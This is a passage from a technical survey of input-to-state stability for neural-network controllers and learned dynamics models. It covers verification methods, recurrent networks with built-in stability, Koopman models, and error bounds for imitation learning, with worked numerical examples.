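Wei and colleagues' program reports success if its lower bound on Φ is nonnegative, or if its upper bound is nonnegative and the two bounds differ by no more than the tolerance of 0.000001. In the second case, the inequality may fail by up to that tolerance. For their two largest systems, the required rate of decrease is 0.000001·|x|, which is smaller than the tolerance wherever |x| is below 1. At those states, a reported success rules out a very slow rise in V only if the lower bound is nonnegative.

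### Gain bounds on the network

An older approach needs no V at all. It treats the controller as a block with a limited gain and applies the small-gain theorem. Take

x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + u(k) + w(k),  u = π(x).

Consider the system x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + u(k) + w(k), where the network sets u(k) = π(x(k)) and w is the disturbance. Without the controller, the system amplifies the sum of its inputs by at most 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. If a program can verify that |π(x)| ≤ 0.4|x| for every x, the gain around the loop is at most 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and in the long run |x| is at most 2·max|w|/(1 − 0.8) = 10·max|w|. This proves ISS, but the bound does not depend on the sign of the control, so it can be loose. If the network is π(x) = −0.4x, the loop is x(k+1) = 0.1x(k) + w(k), and the true gain is 1/(1 − 0.1) ≈ 1.11.

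*Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) starts from a bound of this type for linear systems with some model error, then replaces it with a set test. Programs that verify image classifiers can compute the range of a network's outputs over a given range of inputs. The test looks for a range of measurements and a range of commands such that measurements in the first range produce commands in the second, and those commands keep the measurements in the first range even under the worst disturbance.

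Suppose the controller in the example is π(x) = 0.8x, cut off at ±0.5. The loop factor is now 1.6, so the gain argument fails. But if |x| ≤ 1.2 and |w| ≤ 0.1, the next state is at most 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.2 in size, so the state never leaves that range. This set test proves only that the state stays bounded. With w = 0, the loop is unstable at zero because x(k+1) = 1.3x(k) near zero, and a nonzero state settles at 1 or −1.

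The test doesn't require the controller to be continuous, so it also covers controllers with rounding or switching. On a cart balancing a pole, it gave a result five times better than the gain bound. Wang and colleagues also wrote a program that chooses disturbances to make the loop fail, and it found failures that extensive random simulation had missed. More recent work tends to combine the same kind of network bounds with a Lyapunov function. For example, Ledesma Martin and Pauli use these bounds to set up their mixed-integer program.

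### Models that come from noisy data

All of these checks need a model f. If the model is estimated from noisy measurements, several models fit the data, and the proof should hold for each of them.

Suppose x' = ax + u, where a is unknown and measurements of x' are wrong by at most 0.1. A reading of 0.95 at x = 1, u = 0 means a is between 0.85 and 1.05. A reading of 2.1 at x = 2, u = 0 means a is between 1 and 1.1. Only values from 1 to 1.05 fit both. Under the control law u = −2x and a disturbance d, the closed loop is x' = (a − 2)x + d, with a − 2 between −1 and −0.95. The loop is therefore ISS for every model consistent with the data, with a gain of at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05.

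*Data-driven input-to-state stabilization* does this for polynomial systems that are affine in the control. The designer must know which monomials may occur in the dynamics, but not their coefficients. Each measurement restricts the possible coefficients, and an ellipsoid encloses those that remain. A sum-of-squares program then searches for a polynomial controller, a function V and comparison functions that satisfy the ISS inequality for all coefficients in the ellipsoid. The noise in the data must stay within a known bound, but the disturbance during operation can have any size and can act through the actuator or directly on the process.

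Sontag's correction term would not work here because it depends on G, which is unknown, so each possible model would need its own correction. Searching for V and the controller together is harder because they multiply each other in the inequality. One version of the program alternately fixes one and solves for the other, which requires a reasonable first guess. Another restricts both to a special form, which makes the problem convex but rules out some solutions.

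The controllers in that 2024 paper are polynomials. Hu and colleagues train neural controllers for every model consistent with noisy data, and allow functions such as sines in the dynamics. For the proof they use dReal, a solver that splits the region and evaluates formulas on whole intervals. However, they assume that noise affects only the recorded data and that nothing disturbs the loop in operation, so they prove asymptotic stability and give no gain. Their examples are:

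- the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic system with three state variables, for states within 1 of zero in each variable, from 300 noise-free samples;
- a magnetically levitated ball with three state variables, for air gaps within 1.5 mm of the target, from 50 noise-free samples;
- an inverted pendulum with two state variables, for angles up to 3.14 radians and speeds up to 2 radians per second, from 50 samples with errors of up to 0.01.

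More data makes their condition harder to satisfy, because they bound the total energy of the noise over all samples, and this bound grows with the number of samples. An additional measurement can only narrow the set of models that fit every sample, but it also raises their allowance for noise. For the two measurements of *a* above, their description would allow values from 0.967 to 1.093, a range 2.5 times as wide as the true one. They could still prove stability for the pendulum with 1,000 samples.

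### Near the equilibrium

Verification programs usually fail close to the equilibrium, where V and V' both tend to zero and the margin in the inequality becomes smaller than the calculation error. For example, suppose a program uses interval arithmetic to evaluate −x² for x between −0.01 and 0.01. If it multiplies −x by x without noticing that the factors are related, it gets a range from −0.0001 to 0.0001. The true value is never positive, but the program cannot rule out a positive one, and some box still touches zero however many times the program splits the interval.

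The usual fix is to exclude a small ball around the equilibrium from the check. Trajectories then end up in the smallest level set of V that contains the ball, and their behaviour inside it is unknown. An inequality that would have given ISS now gives practical ISS, with the size of that level set as the added constant. If V lies between |x|² and 4|x|², for example, an excluded radius of 0.05 leads to a constant of 0.1. This matters little if a lasting disturbance would keep the state at that distance anyway. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also exclude a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, and note that this can support practical stability but not convergence to the target.

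Hu and colleagues use a second argument to cover the excluded ball around the equilibrium. A smooth closed loop is almost linear near the equilibrium, so they compute a quadratic Lyapunov function for the linear part. They then use bounds on the second derivatives of the dynamics to determine how far from equilibrium that function still decreases. This distance sets a threshold that the radius of the excluded ball must stay below. In their scaled coordinates, the radius and the threshold were 0.1 and 0.83 for the Lorenz system, 0.04 and 0.062 for the levitated ball, and 0.05 and 0.21 for the pendulum.

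This last step is not a proof, because Hu and colleagues base their bounds on the largest second derivative among densely sampled points, and the true maximum could lie between those points. The threshold is inversely proportional to these bounds. The conclusion for the Lorenz system would still hold if the bounds were too low by a factor of 8, but a factor of 1.6 would be enough to invalidate the conclusion for the levitated ball. Guaranteed bounds, like those that Wei and colleagues compute for their networks, would make this step a proof.

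### Staying inside the checked region

An inequality checked on a region applies only while the state is in that region. For a bounded region, the inequality alone is also weaker than it looks. If V is smooth and decreases without disturbances, some σ always satisfies the dissipative form, because a bounded region limits how much any disturbance can add to V'. Sontag's fragile loop with V = x²/2 satisfies

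V' ≤ −x² + 30|d|

for all |x| ≤ 3, although the loop is only locally ISS.

Keeping the state within |x| ≤ 3 requires a limit on the disturbance. At |x| = 3, V falls only if 30|d| is less than 9, so the region is invariant for disturbances below 0.3. On the larger region |x| ≤ 10, the factor 30 becomes 1,010, and the limit drops to 0.099. Both limits are exact for this loop. A local certificate should therefore state both a region and a disturbance bound.

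For Wei and colleagues' pendulum, the box of states covers all angles and speeds of up to 3 radians per second. The invariant level set of V fills 72% of this box, compared with 23% for an LQR controller and 29% for the 2019 method of Chang, Roohi and Gao. For the cart-pole, the invariant set fills only 5.4% of the box, still far more than the 0.19% for LQR.

In discrete time, the state can jump over the edge of the region in a single step. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore add a shell around the region, wide enough to contain every possible next state, and compute the smallest value of V on the shell. Because V decreases, a state whose V is below that value cannot land in the shell at the next step, so the corresponding level set is invariant.

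With a disturbance, the shell must also contain every next state the disturbance could cause, and V must not rise past the chosen level. Suppose a program has checked V(k+1) ≤ 0.9V(k) + |w(k)|² wherever V ≤ 1. This guarantees that the set V ≤ 1 is invariant only if |w|² ≤ 0.1, or |w| ≤ 0.316. A disturbance of 0.5 could raise V to 1.15, where the program has not checked the inequality. Certificates that hold for all states, such as those from Korda's program without a restriction on x, avoid this problem.

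### Cost and scale

Wei and colleagues used a desktop computer with one graphics processor to measure how long it takes to prove that V decreases. The table compares their program with dReal, which runs on an ordinary processor. All entries are for a V with one hidden layer of 128 units.

| System | State variables | Disturbance | Excluded radius μ | Wei and colleagues | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
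| Inverted pendulum | 2 | torque up to 0.1 N·m, plus friction | 0.3 | 0.7 s | 16 min, or over 1 h |
| Unicycle following a circle | 2 | turning-rate error up to 0.1 rad/s | 0.2 | 1.9 s | 3.8 s |
| Third-order test system | 3 | up to 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.3 s | 2 min, or over 1 h |
| Cart-pole | 4 | friction of about 0.02 N | 0.05 | 13 s | over 4 h |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | wind acceleration up to 0.003 m/s² | 0.12 | 8.4 min | over 6 h |
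| Robot arm | 8 | vertical force up to 0.025 N | 0.24 | 9.5 h | over 12 h |

The disturbances for the larger systems are tiny. An acceleration of 0.003 m/s² is 0.03% of gravity, and 0.025 N is the weight of 2.5 grams. The regions are also small. The quadrotor must start within 0.4 m of its target horizontally and 0.3 m vertically. The guaranteed final distance is large by comparison. For the arm, the excluded radius alone is almost half of the allowed range of each joint position, while in simulation the state settled to within 0.05. The largest of these proofs are feasible, but they are still far from covering disturbances as large as a person bumping into the robot.

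Branch-and-bound needs more computation as the number of state variables grows. Wei and colleagues derive a worst-case limit on the number of boxes for smooth functions. On a cube of side 1, with first and second derivatives of at most 1 and a tolerance of 0.001, the limit in two dimensions is 2 million boxes if the program uses only the first derivatives and 2,000 if it also uses the second. In eight dimensions, the limits are about 4·10²⁷ and 4·10¹⁵. Real runs need far fewer boxes because the search discards most of them early, but both limits grow exponentially with dimension.

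A larger network is less of a problem. Going from one hidden layer to three hardly changed the time for the pendulum and raised it from 13 to 78 seconds for the cart-pole.

Sum-of-squares programs do not divide the region, which is why Korda could handle 50 state variables, but each neuron adds variables to the polynomials. With 100 variables in total, a proof with quadratic polynomials involves a matrix with 101 rows. Degree four needs 5,151 rows, and degree six needs 176,851. A large network therefore limits the method to simple certificates, regardless of the number of states.

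For larger systems made of separate parts, Wei and colleagues suggest using that structure. The small-gain theorem is one way to do this. Two checks with four state variables each could take seconds or minutes, while a single check with eight takes hours. But the theorem requires each part to be ISS with respect to the other's state, with small enough gains, and a proof of boundedness under one fixed disturbance bound does not provide those gains.

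## Networks that satisfy the bound by construction

A designer can choose a family of networks in which every setting of the parameters gives an ISS loop, instead of checking the controller after training. Gradient descent can then search the family freely, and stopping early reduces performance but does not affect stability. Without such a restriction, training alone does not guarantee stability. Schoellig and colleagues list the closed-loop guarantee of model-free reinforcement learning as "none intrinsic".

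Many networks with built-in stability are models of the plant (the system to be controlled), not controllers. Their guarantee covers the model's predictions, so the real control loop needs a separate argument.

### Learning a map from disturbances to actions

Suppose that the plant is already stable, on its own or under a simple controller, and the designer wants better performance. Write the plant as x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + w(k). A controller that measures the state and knows f can reconstruct the latest disturbance by subtraction:

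ŵ(k−1) = x(k) − f(x(k−1), u(k−1)).

In *Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems*, Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate (2024) use a trainable map M with memory to compute the control from the starting state and these reconstructed disturbances.

If f is exact, ŵ equals w whatever the controller did before. The control then depends on the disturbances but not on its own earlier effects, so the closed loop behaves as a chain in which w drives M, and M and w together drive the plant. If the plant and M are both ISS, so is the chain.

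For the system x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + u(k) + w(k), the map u(k) = −0.5ŵ(k−1), where ŵ(−1) stands for x(0), gives x(k+1) = w(k) at every step. Each disturbance disappears after one step, and the gain falls from 2 to 1. A badly trained map, u(k) = −10ŵ(k−1), raises the gain to 20, but the loop is still ISS. Ordinary feedback with the same factor, u(k) = −10x(k), gives x(k+1) = −9.5x(k) + w(k), which diverges.

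Furieri and colleagues state their theorem for signals with a finite p-norm. For p = 2, disturbances of finite energy produce states of finite energy, and for p = ∞, bounded disturbances produce bounded states. The version for bounded signals is weaker than ISS because the effect of the starting state need not fade. For example, a map that always returns u = x(0) satisfies this version, but the state in the example then settles at 2x(0). They build M from recurrent equilibrium networks, whose memory fades for every parameter value, so the effect of the starting state cannot persist in this way.

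In principle, the restriction excludes no controller that keeps the loop stable. Any such controller defines a stable map from disturbances to actions, and using that map as M reproduces the controller. This is a nonlinear analogue of the Youla parametrisation. In practice, a network with finitely many parameters can represent only some of these maps.

The guarantee applies to the real closed loop, but it assumes a stable or pre-stabilised plant, a measured state and an exact model. If the model is inexact, ŵ depends partly on the state, which creates a feedback loop through M. The gain of M must then stay below a limit that depends on the model error.

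*Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems* (2025) handles actuator limits by adding a projection that moves the learned part of the control to the nearest permitted value. If the permitted set is convex and contains zero, the projection never makes a control larger, so it cannot increase the gain of the map.

### Replacing the map during operation

A fixed map suits only the conditions its training covered. Replacing it during operation is risky, even if each map is safe by itself. For example, a controller may let the state grow fourfold before bringing it down, so switching controllers at every peak could multiply the state by four each time.

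Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, permit a replacement only when the state is small enough for the new map. Let G be the gain of the plant and m the gain of the new map. At the update time tᵢ, the new map starts with an empty memory and takes x(tᵢ) as its first input. Until the next update,

|x| ≤ G(m + 1)·(|x(tᵢ)| + max|w|).

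The update goes ahead only if G(m + 1)·|x(tᵢ)| ≤ rᵢ, where rᵢ is a limit set for the i-th update. For a given rᵢ, a larger state requires a map with a smaller G(m + 1). After a permitted update, |x| is at most rᵢ + G(m + 1)·max|w|.

To obtain ISS, the budgets must shrink. For updates at fixed intervals, Saccani and colleagues choose

rᵢ = dᵢ·G(m₀ + 1)·|x(0)| + c·max|w|,

where m₀ is the gain of the first map, c is a positive constant, and the numbers dᵢ decrease strictly to zero from d₀ ≥ 1. If no map has a gain above m̄, the state between update i and the next satisfies

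|x(k)| ≤ dᵢ·G(m₀ + 1)·|x(0)| + (c + G(m̄ + 1))·max|w|.

Because dᵢ tends to zero, this is an ISS bound.

Suppose that G = 2, every map has a gain of at most 1, dᵢ = 0.8ⁱ and c = 10. The state starts at 10 and the disturbance stays below 0.1. At the tenth update the budget is 40·0.107 + 1 = 5.3. If the state is then 1.2, any map with gain up to 1 may replace the current one. If the state is 2, the new map's gain can be at most 0.32, and if it is 3, the map cannot be replaced. The long-run bound is 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. A single fixed map with fading memory and the same gain would have a bound of 0.4, so allowing updates raises the guaranteed bound by 1.0.

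The theorem assumes that every scheduled update passes the test. When one fails, the algorithm keeps the current map, which preserves stability in the p-norm sense but interrupts the shrinking sequence. The budget also contains max|w|, which includes future disturbances, so a designer would have to substitute a known upper limit W, which gives practical ISS with the constant c·W.

In simulation, Saccani and colleagues sent two robots through a narrow gap and attempted an update every two time steps, or 0.1 seconds. Over 50 runs, the average cost was 35.1% lower than with a fixed map trained in advance by Furieri and colleagues' method. When sudden impulses hit the robots, it was 40.3% lower. In a second test, with moving obstacles, the method beat a planner that recomputed a sequence of actions at each step. Both experiments use p = 2, so they illustrate the energy guarantee but do not test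 the ISS bound. The method needs an exact model and an upper bound on G, and Saccani and colleagues leave model mismatch to future work.

### Recurrent networks with limited weights

A recurrent network has an internal state that it updates at each time step. Engineers often train such a network on recorded inputs and outputs of a plant, then use the resulting model to design a controller. In the ISS bound for the model, x is the network's internal state, and the plant's control input u takes the place of the disturbance.

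The gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory network (LSTM) use gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much old and new information enters the state. A GRU with one unit is

x(k+1) = z·x(k) + (1 − z)·tanh(r·f·x(k) + a·u(k) + b),

where z and f are gates and r, a and b are weights. The new state is an average of the old state and a number between −1 and 1, so a state that starts in that range stays there, whatever the weights. That alone does not make the unit ISS.

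Let f̄ be the largest value that the gate f can reach, and let q = |r|·f̄. Since |tanh s| ≤ |s|,

|x(k+1)| ≤ z|x(k)| + (1 − z)·(q|x(k)| + |a|·|u(k)| + |b|).

Suppose q < 1 and set L = (|a|·max|u| + |b|)/(1 − q). Subtracting L from both sides gives

|x(k+1)| − L ≤ (z + (1 − z)q)·(|x(k)| − L).

The gate z also has a largest value z̄ below 1, so the factor on the right is at most λ = z̄ + (1 − z̄)q, which is less than 1. Therefore |x(k)| ≤ λ^k·|x(0)| + L.

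In *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020) prove the condition for whole layers, with the largest absolute row sum of the recurrent weight matrix in place of |r|. For inputs and states of size at most 1, they find f̄ by summing the absolute values of the gate's weights and applying the gate function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) to the sum. If the gate f has weights of 0.2 on x and on u and no bias, f̄ is σ(0.4), or about 0.60. With r = 1, a = 0.3 and b = 0, the unit is then ISS with a gain of about 0.75.

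De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit Neural Networks* that this is, strictly speaking, practical ISS when b is nonzero.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. At r = 1.9 in the example, q is 1.14 and the test fails, although the unit is still ISS. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) attributes the conservatism of such tests to worst-case bounds on the weights and slopes. At r = 2.5 the unit is not ISS. Without input, it settles at 0.785 if it starts positive and at −0.625 if it starts negative, so it permanently stores the sign of its starting state. An ISS network cannot have such memory, so it is a poor model of a plant that latches into one of two positions.

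For an LSTM with one unit, the same argument gives f̄ + ī·|r| < 1, where f̄ and ī are the largest values of the forget and input gates. If the network can retain 90% of its old state, ī·|r| must be below 0.1. *LSTM Neural Networks* (2019) gave an early ISS condition on LSTM weights. In *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks*, De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2025) prove the condition above for whole layers. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) relaxes an older condition by using an invariant set for the network's state.

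Echo state networks are simpler, because their recurrent weights are random and fixed and only the output weights are trained. For one unit, x(k+1) = tanh(r·x(k) + a·u(k)), the condition for ISS is |r| < 1, which also implies incremental ISS because tanh never increases the distance between two numbers. For larger networks, *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (2021) requires the norm of the recurrent matrix to be below 1 and adds a second inequality involving the output weights.

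Incremental ISS is useful for models because the right starting value of the internal state is unknown, and this property makes the effect of a wrong guess fade over time. For a GRU, incremental ISS requires a stricter condition than ISS, because two copies of the network in different states also have different gate values.

### What the weight conditions cost

Standard training software does not handle such inequalities directly. Bonassi and colleagues add a penalty for violating them and stop training only once the network satisfies them. *Stable Recurrent Models* (2018) instead projects the weights onto a set for which the network is stable after every gradient step.

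Bonassi and colleagues tested the penalty on a simulated system of four connected water tanks. The network with incremental ISS reached an average fit of 97.05%, and an unconstrained network reached 97.21%. Training took 640 passes through the data with the penalty and 383 without it. The tanks appeared to be incrementally ISS in 2,000 random simulations, so the constraint was consistent with the system being modeled.

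The 2025 LSTM study by De Carli and colleagues found that ISS networks predicted temperatures better than unconstrained ones on real data from an industrial oven. This is limited evidence because the test set was one experiment out of twelve, and the authors tuned layer sizes and learning rate for the constrained networks, then reused those settings for the unconstrained ones.

The choice of architecture can affect how well a stable network models a system. The minimal gated unit has two sets of weights, one fewer than a GRU. In the 2026 study by De Carli and colleagues, a stable version of this unit captured the dynamics of Silverbox, a benchmark with real measurements, while other stable recurrent networks did not converge to a reliable model.

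Some architectures need no inequality at all. De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove that a network whose one-unit form is

x(k+1) = f·tanh(x(k)) + i·tanh(a·u(k) + b)

is ISS for all weights, again with a constant for the bias. The old state enters with a factor f below 1, and the new information doesn't depend on the state except through the gate i. Incremental ISS still needs a condition, which the trained networks in their experiments consistently violated. Their decoupled-gate network removes the state from both gates and is then incrementally ISS for all weights. A single layer loses the ability to adjust its gates to its own state, though deeper layers recover some of this because they receive the states of earlier ones.

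The guarantee holds for all weights, but the gain it gives can be too large to be useful. If the argument of the gate f can reach 10, f can reach 0.99995, and the proof's bound on the effect of past inputs is then about 22,000 times the effect of a single input.

### From a stable model to a stable loop

An ISS model can become unstable under feedback. The model x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + u(k) is ISS, but the controller u = −2x gives the unstable loop x(k+1) = −1.5x(k). The bound covers external inputs, whereas feedback makes the input depend on the state. The designer therefore needs a further argument that the loop is stable, such as the small-gain theorem or a stability proof for the controller.

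The constraint can also make an unstable plant appear stable. If the true system is x(k+1) = 1.05x(k) + u(k), a state of 0.1 grows to 1.15 in 50 steps without control. A model with built-in stability and no bias predicts that the state eventually decays, however much data the designer collects.

A different design gives a guarantee for the real loop with almost any network. Banderchuk, Coutinho and Camponogara (2023), in *Combining Robust Control and Machine Learning for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems*, first compute a robust controller and then add the output of an echo state network to its command. They treat that output as a disturbance of known maximum size. The dynamics must be polynomial in the state, with uncertain parameters in known ranges, but the plant may be unstable without control. With a scaled vector w that contains both the network output and the outside disturbance, the robust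 controller ensures

V(k+1) − V(k) ≤ μ(|w(k)|² − V(k)),  0 < μ < 1.

If |w| ≤ 1, the set V ≤ 1 is invariant for any network output within the allowed limit. Training can therefore optimize performance alone.

The proof uses only the bound on the network's output, so the guarantee is no tighter when the network helps. Suppose the system under the robust controller is x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + v(k) + w(k), where the network output v is at most 0.4 in magnitude and the disturbance w at most 0.1. The guaranteed long-run bound on |x| is 2·(0.4 + 0.1) = 1, compared with 0.2 without the network, even if the trained network cancels most of the disturbance. With respect to w alone, the loop is only practically ISS, because v need not be zero at the target.

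### Linear models with a stable matrix built in

A Koopman model replaces the state with a longer list of functions ψ(x) that evolve linearly. For x₁' = −x₁, x₂' = −3x₂ + x₁², the list (x₁, x₂, x₁²) works exactly, because (x₁²)' = −2x₁². Most systems have no exact finite list, so the functions have to be approximate. Feng (2026), in *Input-to-State Stable Bundle Koopman Neural ODEs for Learning Controlled Dynamics*, trains a network to supply 32 of them and a second network r to correct the remaining error:

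ψ' = Kψ + Bu + r,  K = −½QᵀQ + S,  Sᵀ = −S.

K and B may depend on a measured condition such as the length of a pendulum or the mass of a cart. Under the linear part alone, |ψ|² changes at the rate −|Qψ|² because the terms with S cancel, so |ψ| never grows, whatever values training gives Q and S.

That does not yet guarantee ISS, because if Q = 0, ψ rotates without decay and a disturbance at the rotation frequency makes it grow without bound. Feng therefore requires Q to have full rank during training. Subtracting εI from K, with a small fixed ε > 0, would ensure a decay rate of at least ε for all parameter values.

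The correction r can also destabilise the model. Feng's condition on r permits r = κψ, which pushes ψ away from zero and makes ψ' = −ψ + r unstable for κ above 1. The ISS theorem therefore assumes that a further matrix inequality holds at the end of training, even though Feng concludes that the construction makes a later check unnecessary.

The form of K excludes some stable matrices, such as that of the earlier system x₁' = −x₁ + 100x₂, x₂' = −x₂, whose state can grow a great deal before it decays. Measuring x₁ in units 100 times larger brings the matrix into the permitted form, and ψ can learn this kind of change in training. The restriction on K may therefore limit the network only slightly.

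Feng tested one-step predictions on four simulated systems: a pendulum, a cart-pole, a wheeled robot in a corridor and a robot arm. The comparison methods include neural ODEs, in which a network computes the rate of change of the state. The table gives root-mean-square errors over 500 test episodes.

| Method | Pendulum and cart-pole | Wheeled robot and arm |
|---|---|---|
| Plain neural ODE | 0.241 | 0.318 |
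| Koopman model fitted by regression | 0.228 | 0.304 |
| The same, with an ISS check afterwards | 0.175 | 0.241 |
| Neural ODE with a convergence guarantee | 0.152 | 0.208 |
| Neural ODE with the environment as an input | 0.138 | 0.192 |
| Feng's model | 0.101 | 0.134 |

On the pendulum and cart-pole, the model's error is 58% lower than the plain neural ODE's and 27% lower than the best alternative's. Because the model also encodes the environment in a new way, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the stability constraint. The matrix inequality held in all test episodes, compared with 94% for the regression model that is checked afterward.

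In a separate pendulum run, Feng applied the disturbance 0.3·sin(5t) from t = 2 seconds. The plain neural ODE and the regression model accumulated a large error, the two other neural ODEs recovered with visible oscillations, and Feng's model followed the reference most closely. Feng plots this run but gives no separate error values for it. The stated bound uses the total energy of the disturbance, which is infinite for a sine wave that never stops. But the inequality it is derived from, V' ≤ −αV + γ|w|², also gives an ordinary ISS bound, with V at most (γ/α)·max|w|² in the long run.

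All of this concerns the learned model. The method requires only data and a measurement of the environment, not equations for the plant, but its proof assumes that disturbances simply add to ψ'. In the example with x₁², a disturbance d on x₁' adds 2x₁d to the third component, so its effect grows with the state. A bound for the real system would have to account for this effect, the errors in ψ, and the controller.

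Built-in stability also limits which plants the model can represent. Without input, an ISS model in this form has only one rest state, ψ = 0, but an unforced pendulum has two, hanging and upright. If ψ distinguishes these positions, no such model can represent the pendulum exactly on a region that contains both.

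## Model errors and imitation errors as disturbances

A stability proof for a learned model applies to the real system only if it allows for the difference between them. Suppose that the model predicts the next state f̂(x, u), while the real system moves to f(x, u). Under a policy π, the real loop is

x(k+1) = f̂(x(k), π(x(k))) + e(k),

where e(k) is f − f̂ evaluated at the current state and action. The real loop is therefore the model's loop with a disturbance e. The same step works for a policy π̂ that imitates an expert policy π\*. Writing π̂(x) = π\*(x) + Δ(x) turns the learner's loop into the expert's loop with an actuator error Δ(x). If the model's loop or the expert's loop is ISS, a bound on the error gives a bound on the state.

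The error and the state depend on each other. It is therefore circular to measure a small error while the state is small and then use that measurement to prove that the state stays small, because the measurement covers only small states.

### When the error grows with the state

Take the loop

x(k+1) = 0.8x(k) + e(k),  |e| ≤ ε + L|x|,

where ε limits the error at the target and L limits how fast the error grows with distance from it. Combining the two gives

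|x(k+1)| ≤ (0.8 + L)|x(k)| + ε.

If L is less than 0.2, the factor in front of |x(k)| is below 1 and the long-run bound is ε/(0.2 − L). For ε = 0.01 this is 0.05 at L = 0, 0.1 at L = 0.1 and 1 at L = 0.19. The error e = ε + Lx attains these values, so the bound is exact. At L = 0.2 the same error pushes a positive state outwards by 0.01 at every step, forever, and above 0.2 the growth is exponential. (This is the small-gain condition for a system with gain 5 in a loop with an error of gain L.)

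The slope L also affects the loop's gain for an outside disturbance, which is 1/(0.2 − L) and rises from 5 at L = 0 to 100 at L = 0.19. Two models with the same error at the target can therefore differ twentyfold in guaranteed robustness.

An error bound usually holds only where there are data, say for |x| ≤ R. The circularity then disappears if one step from anywhere in that region leads back into it:

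(0.8 + L)R + ε ≤ R.

This holds exactly when R is at least ε/(0.2 − L). With ε = 0.01 and L = 0.19, data covering |x| ≤ 0.5 are not enough, because the worst error can take the state from 0.5 to 0.505, where the model is untested.

### Why a small average error is not enough

Training normally minimises an average error over the data, which bounds neither ε nor L. Suppose an expert keeps the state at a root-mean-square distance of 0.01 from the target, and the learned policy adds an error of 0.3x. The root-mean-square training error is only 0.003, but the loop becomes x(k+1) = 1.1x(k), which diverges.

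For policies of the form u = Kx + b, more varied data solve the problem. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) gives a short proof that splits the mean squared training error into the error in K, weighted by the covariance of the expert's states, and a part from the average offset. If the states have variance at least λ₀ in every direction, the error in K is at most the root-mean-square training error divided by √λ₀. In the example, this bound is 0.003/0.01 = 0.3, which is too large to guarantee stability. If the demonstrations had a spread of 0.1, the same training error would limit the error in K to 0.03, and the loop would be stable.

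A neural network can also be wrong in a small part of a well-covered region. Let the error e equal 0.2 for x between 0.99 and 1.01 and zero elsewhere. A demonstration from the expert's loop x(k+1) = 0.8x(k) visits that interval at most once, so the average error over 100 steps is at most 0.002. But once the learner's state enters the interval, it stays there and converges to 1.

A learned policy can have zero training error and still be unstable. *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* (Tu, Robey and colleagues, 2021) considers a system with two unstable directions. Without control, the state doubles at every step in either direction, and the expert cancels this growth in both. Each run starts in the first direction with probability 1 − 1/n and in the second with probability 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. With n = 1,000, there is a 37% chance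 that no demonstration starts in the second direction. A policy that leaves that direction uncontrolled then fits the data perfectly. If a run starts there, the state grows to about a million times its initial size in 20 steps, so the average final error over all starting states is about 1,000 times the initial size.

### Comparing two trajectories

In imitation, the question is usually how far the learner strays from the expert's path, rather than from an equilibrium. Incremental ISS is the matching property. A system has it if any two trajectories x and x′, with inputs w and w′, satisfy

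|x(k) − x′(k)| ≤ β(|x(0) − x′(0)|, k) + γ(max|w − w′|)

for some class KL function β and class K function γ. Two trajectories with the same input converge to each other whatever their starting states, and a difference in input causes a limited difference in state.

For linear systems this is equivalent to ISS, because the difference of two trajectories obeys the same equation as the state. For nonlinear systems it is stronger. For example, let x(k+1) = g(x(k)) + w(k), where g(x) is 0.2x for |x| ≤ 1, 0.8x for |x| ≥ 1.5, and linear in between. Since |g(x)| never exceeds 0.8|x|, the system is ISS with a gain of at most 5. But under the constant input w = 0.4, a state that starts at 0.5 stays at 0.5 and one that starts at 2 stays at 2, so the two trajectories never approach each other.

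*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) distinguishes an open-loop version of input-to-state stability, in which the inputs are the control actions, from a closed-loop version, in which they are errors added to a policy's actions. The distinction matters because a robot that falls over without control can satisfy the closed-loop version under a good expert, but not the open-loop one.

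If the learner and the expert start from the same state and the expert's loop is incrementally ISS, the distance between their trajectories is at most γ(max|Δ|). This bound is small only if Δ is small at the states the learner visits, while training makes Δ small at the states the expert visits.

### Requiring the learner to be stable

Tu and colleagues avoid this circularity by also requiring the learner's loop to be stable. The expert's action is π̂(x) − Δ(x), so the expert's trajectory is also a trajectory of the learner's loop with the input −Δ. This input consists of errors at the expert's states, which can be measured from the training data. In the scalar example, the learner's loop has a gain of 1/(0.2 − L) and the error at the expert's resting point is ε, so the bound is again ε/(0.2 − L).

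To obtain rates, Tu and colleagues define a variant called incremental gain stability, which limits the sum of the differences over time. For two trajectories from the same start, and as long as differences and inputs are at most 1, it requires

Σ|x(k) − x′(k)|^a ≤ c·Σ|w(k)|,

where w is the input to one trajectory and the other has none. The exponent a is 1 for contracting systems, in which differences shrink exponentially, and larger when small differences fade more slowly. For a policy with q parameters and demonstrations of T steps, the number of demonstrations that suffices for a total imitation error of τ grows like

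q·T^(2a(1 − 1/a²))/τ^(2a).

For a = 1 this is q/τ², regardless of task length. For a = 2 it is q·T³/τ⁴, so halving the permitted error requires 16 times as many demonstrations, and doubling the task length requires eight times as many. The theorem assumes known dynamics, an expert in the policy class being searched, and a learner that satisfies the stability constraint and matches the expert exactly on the training data.

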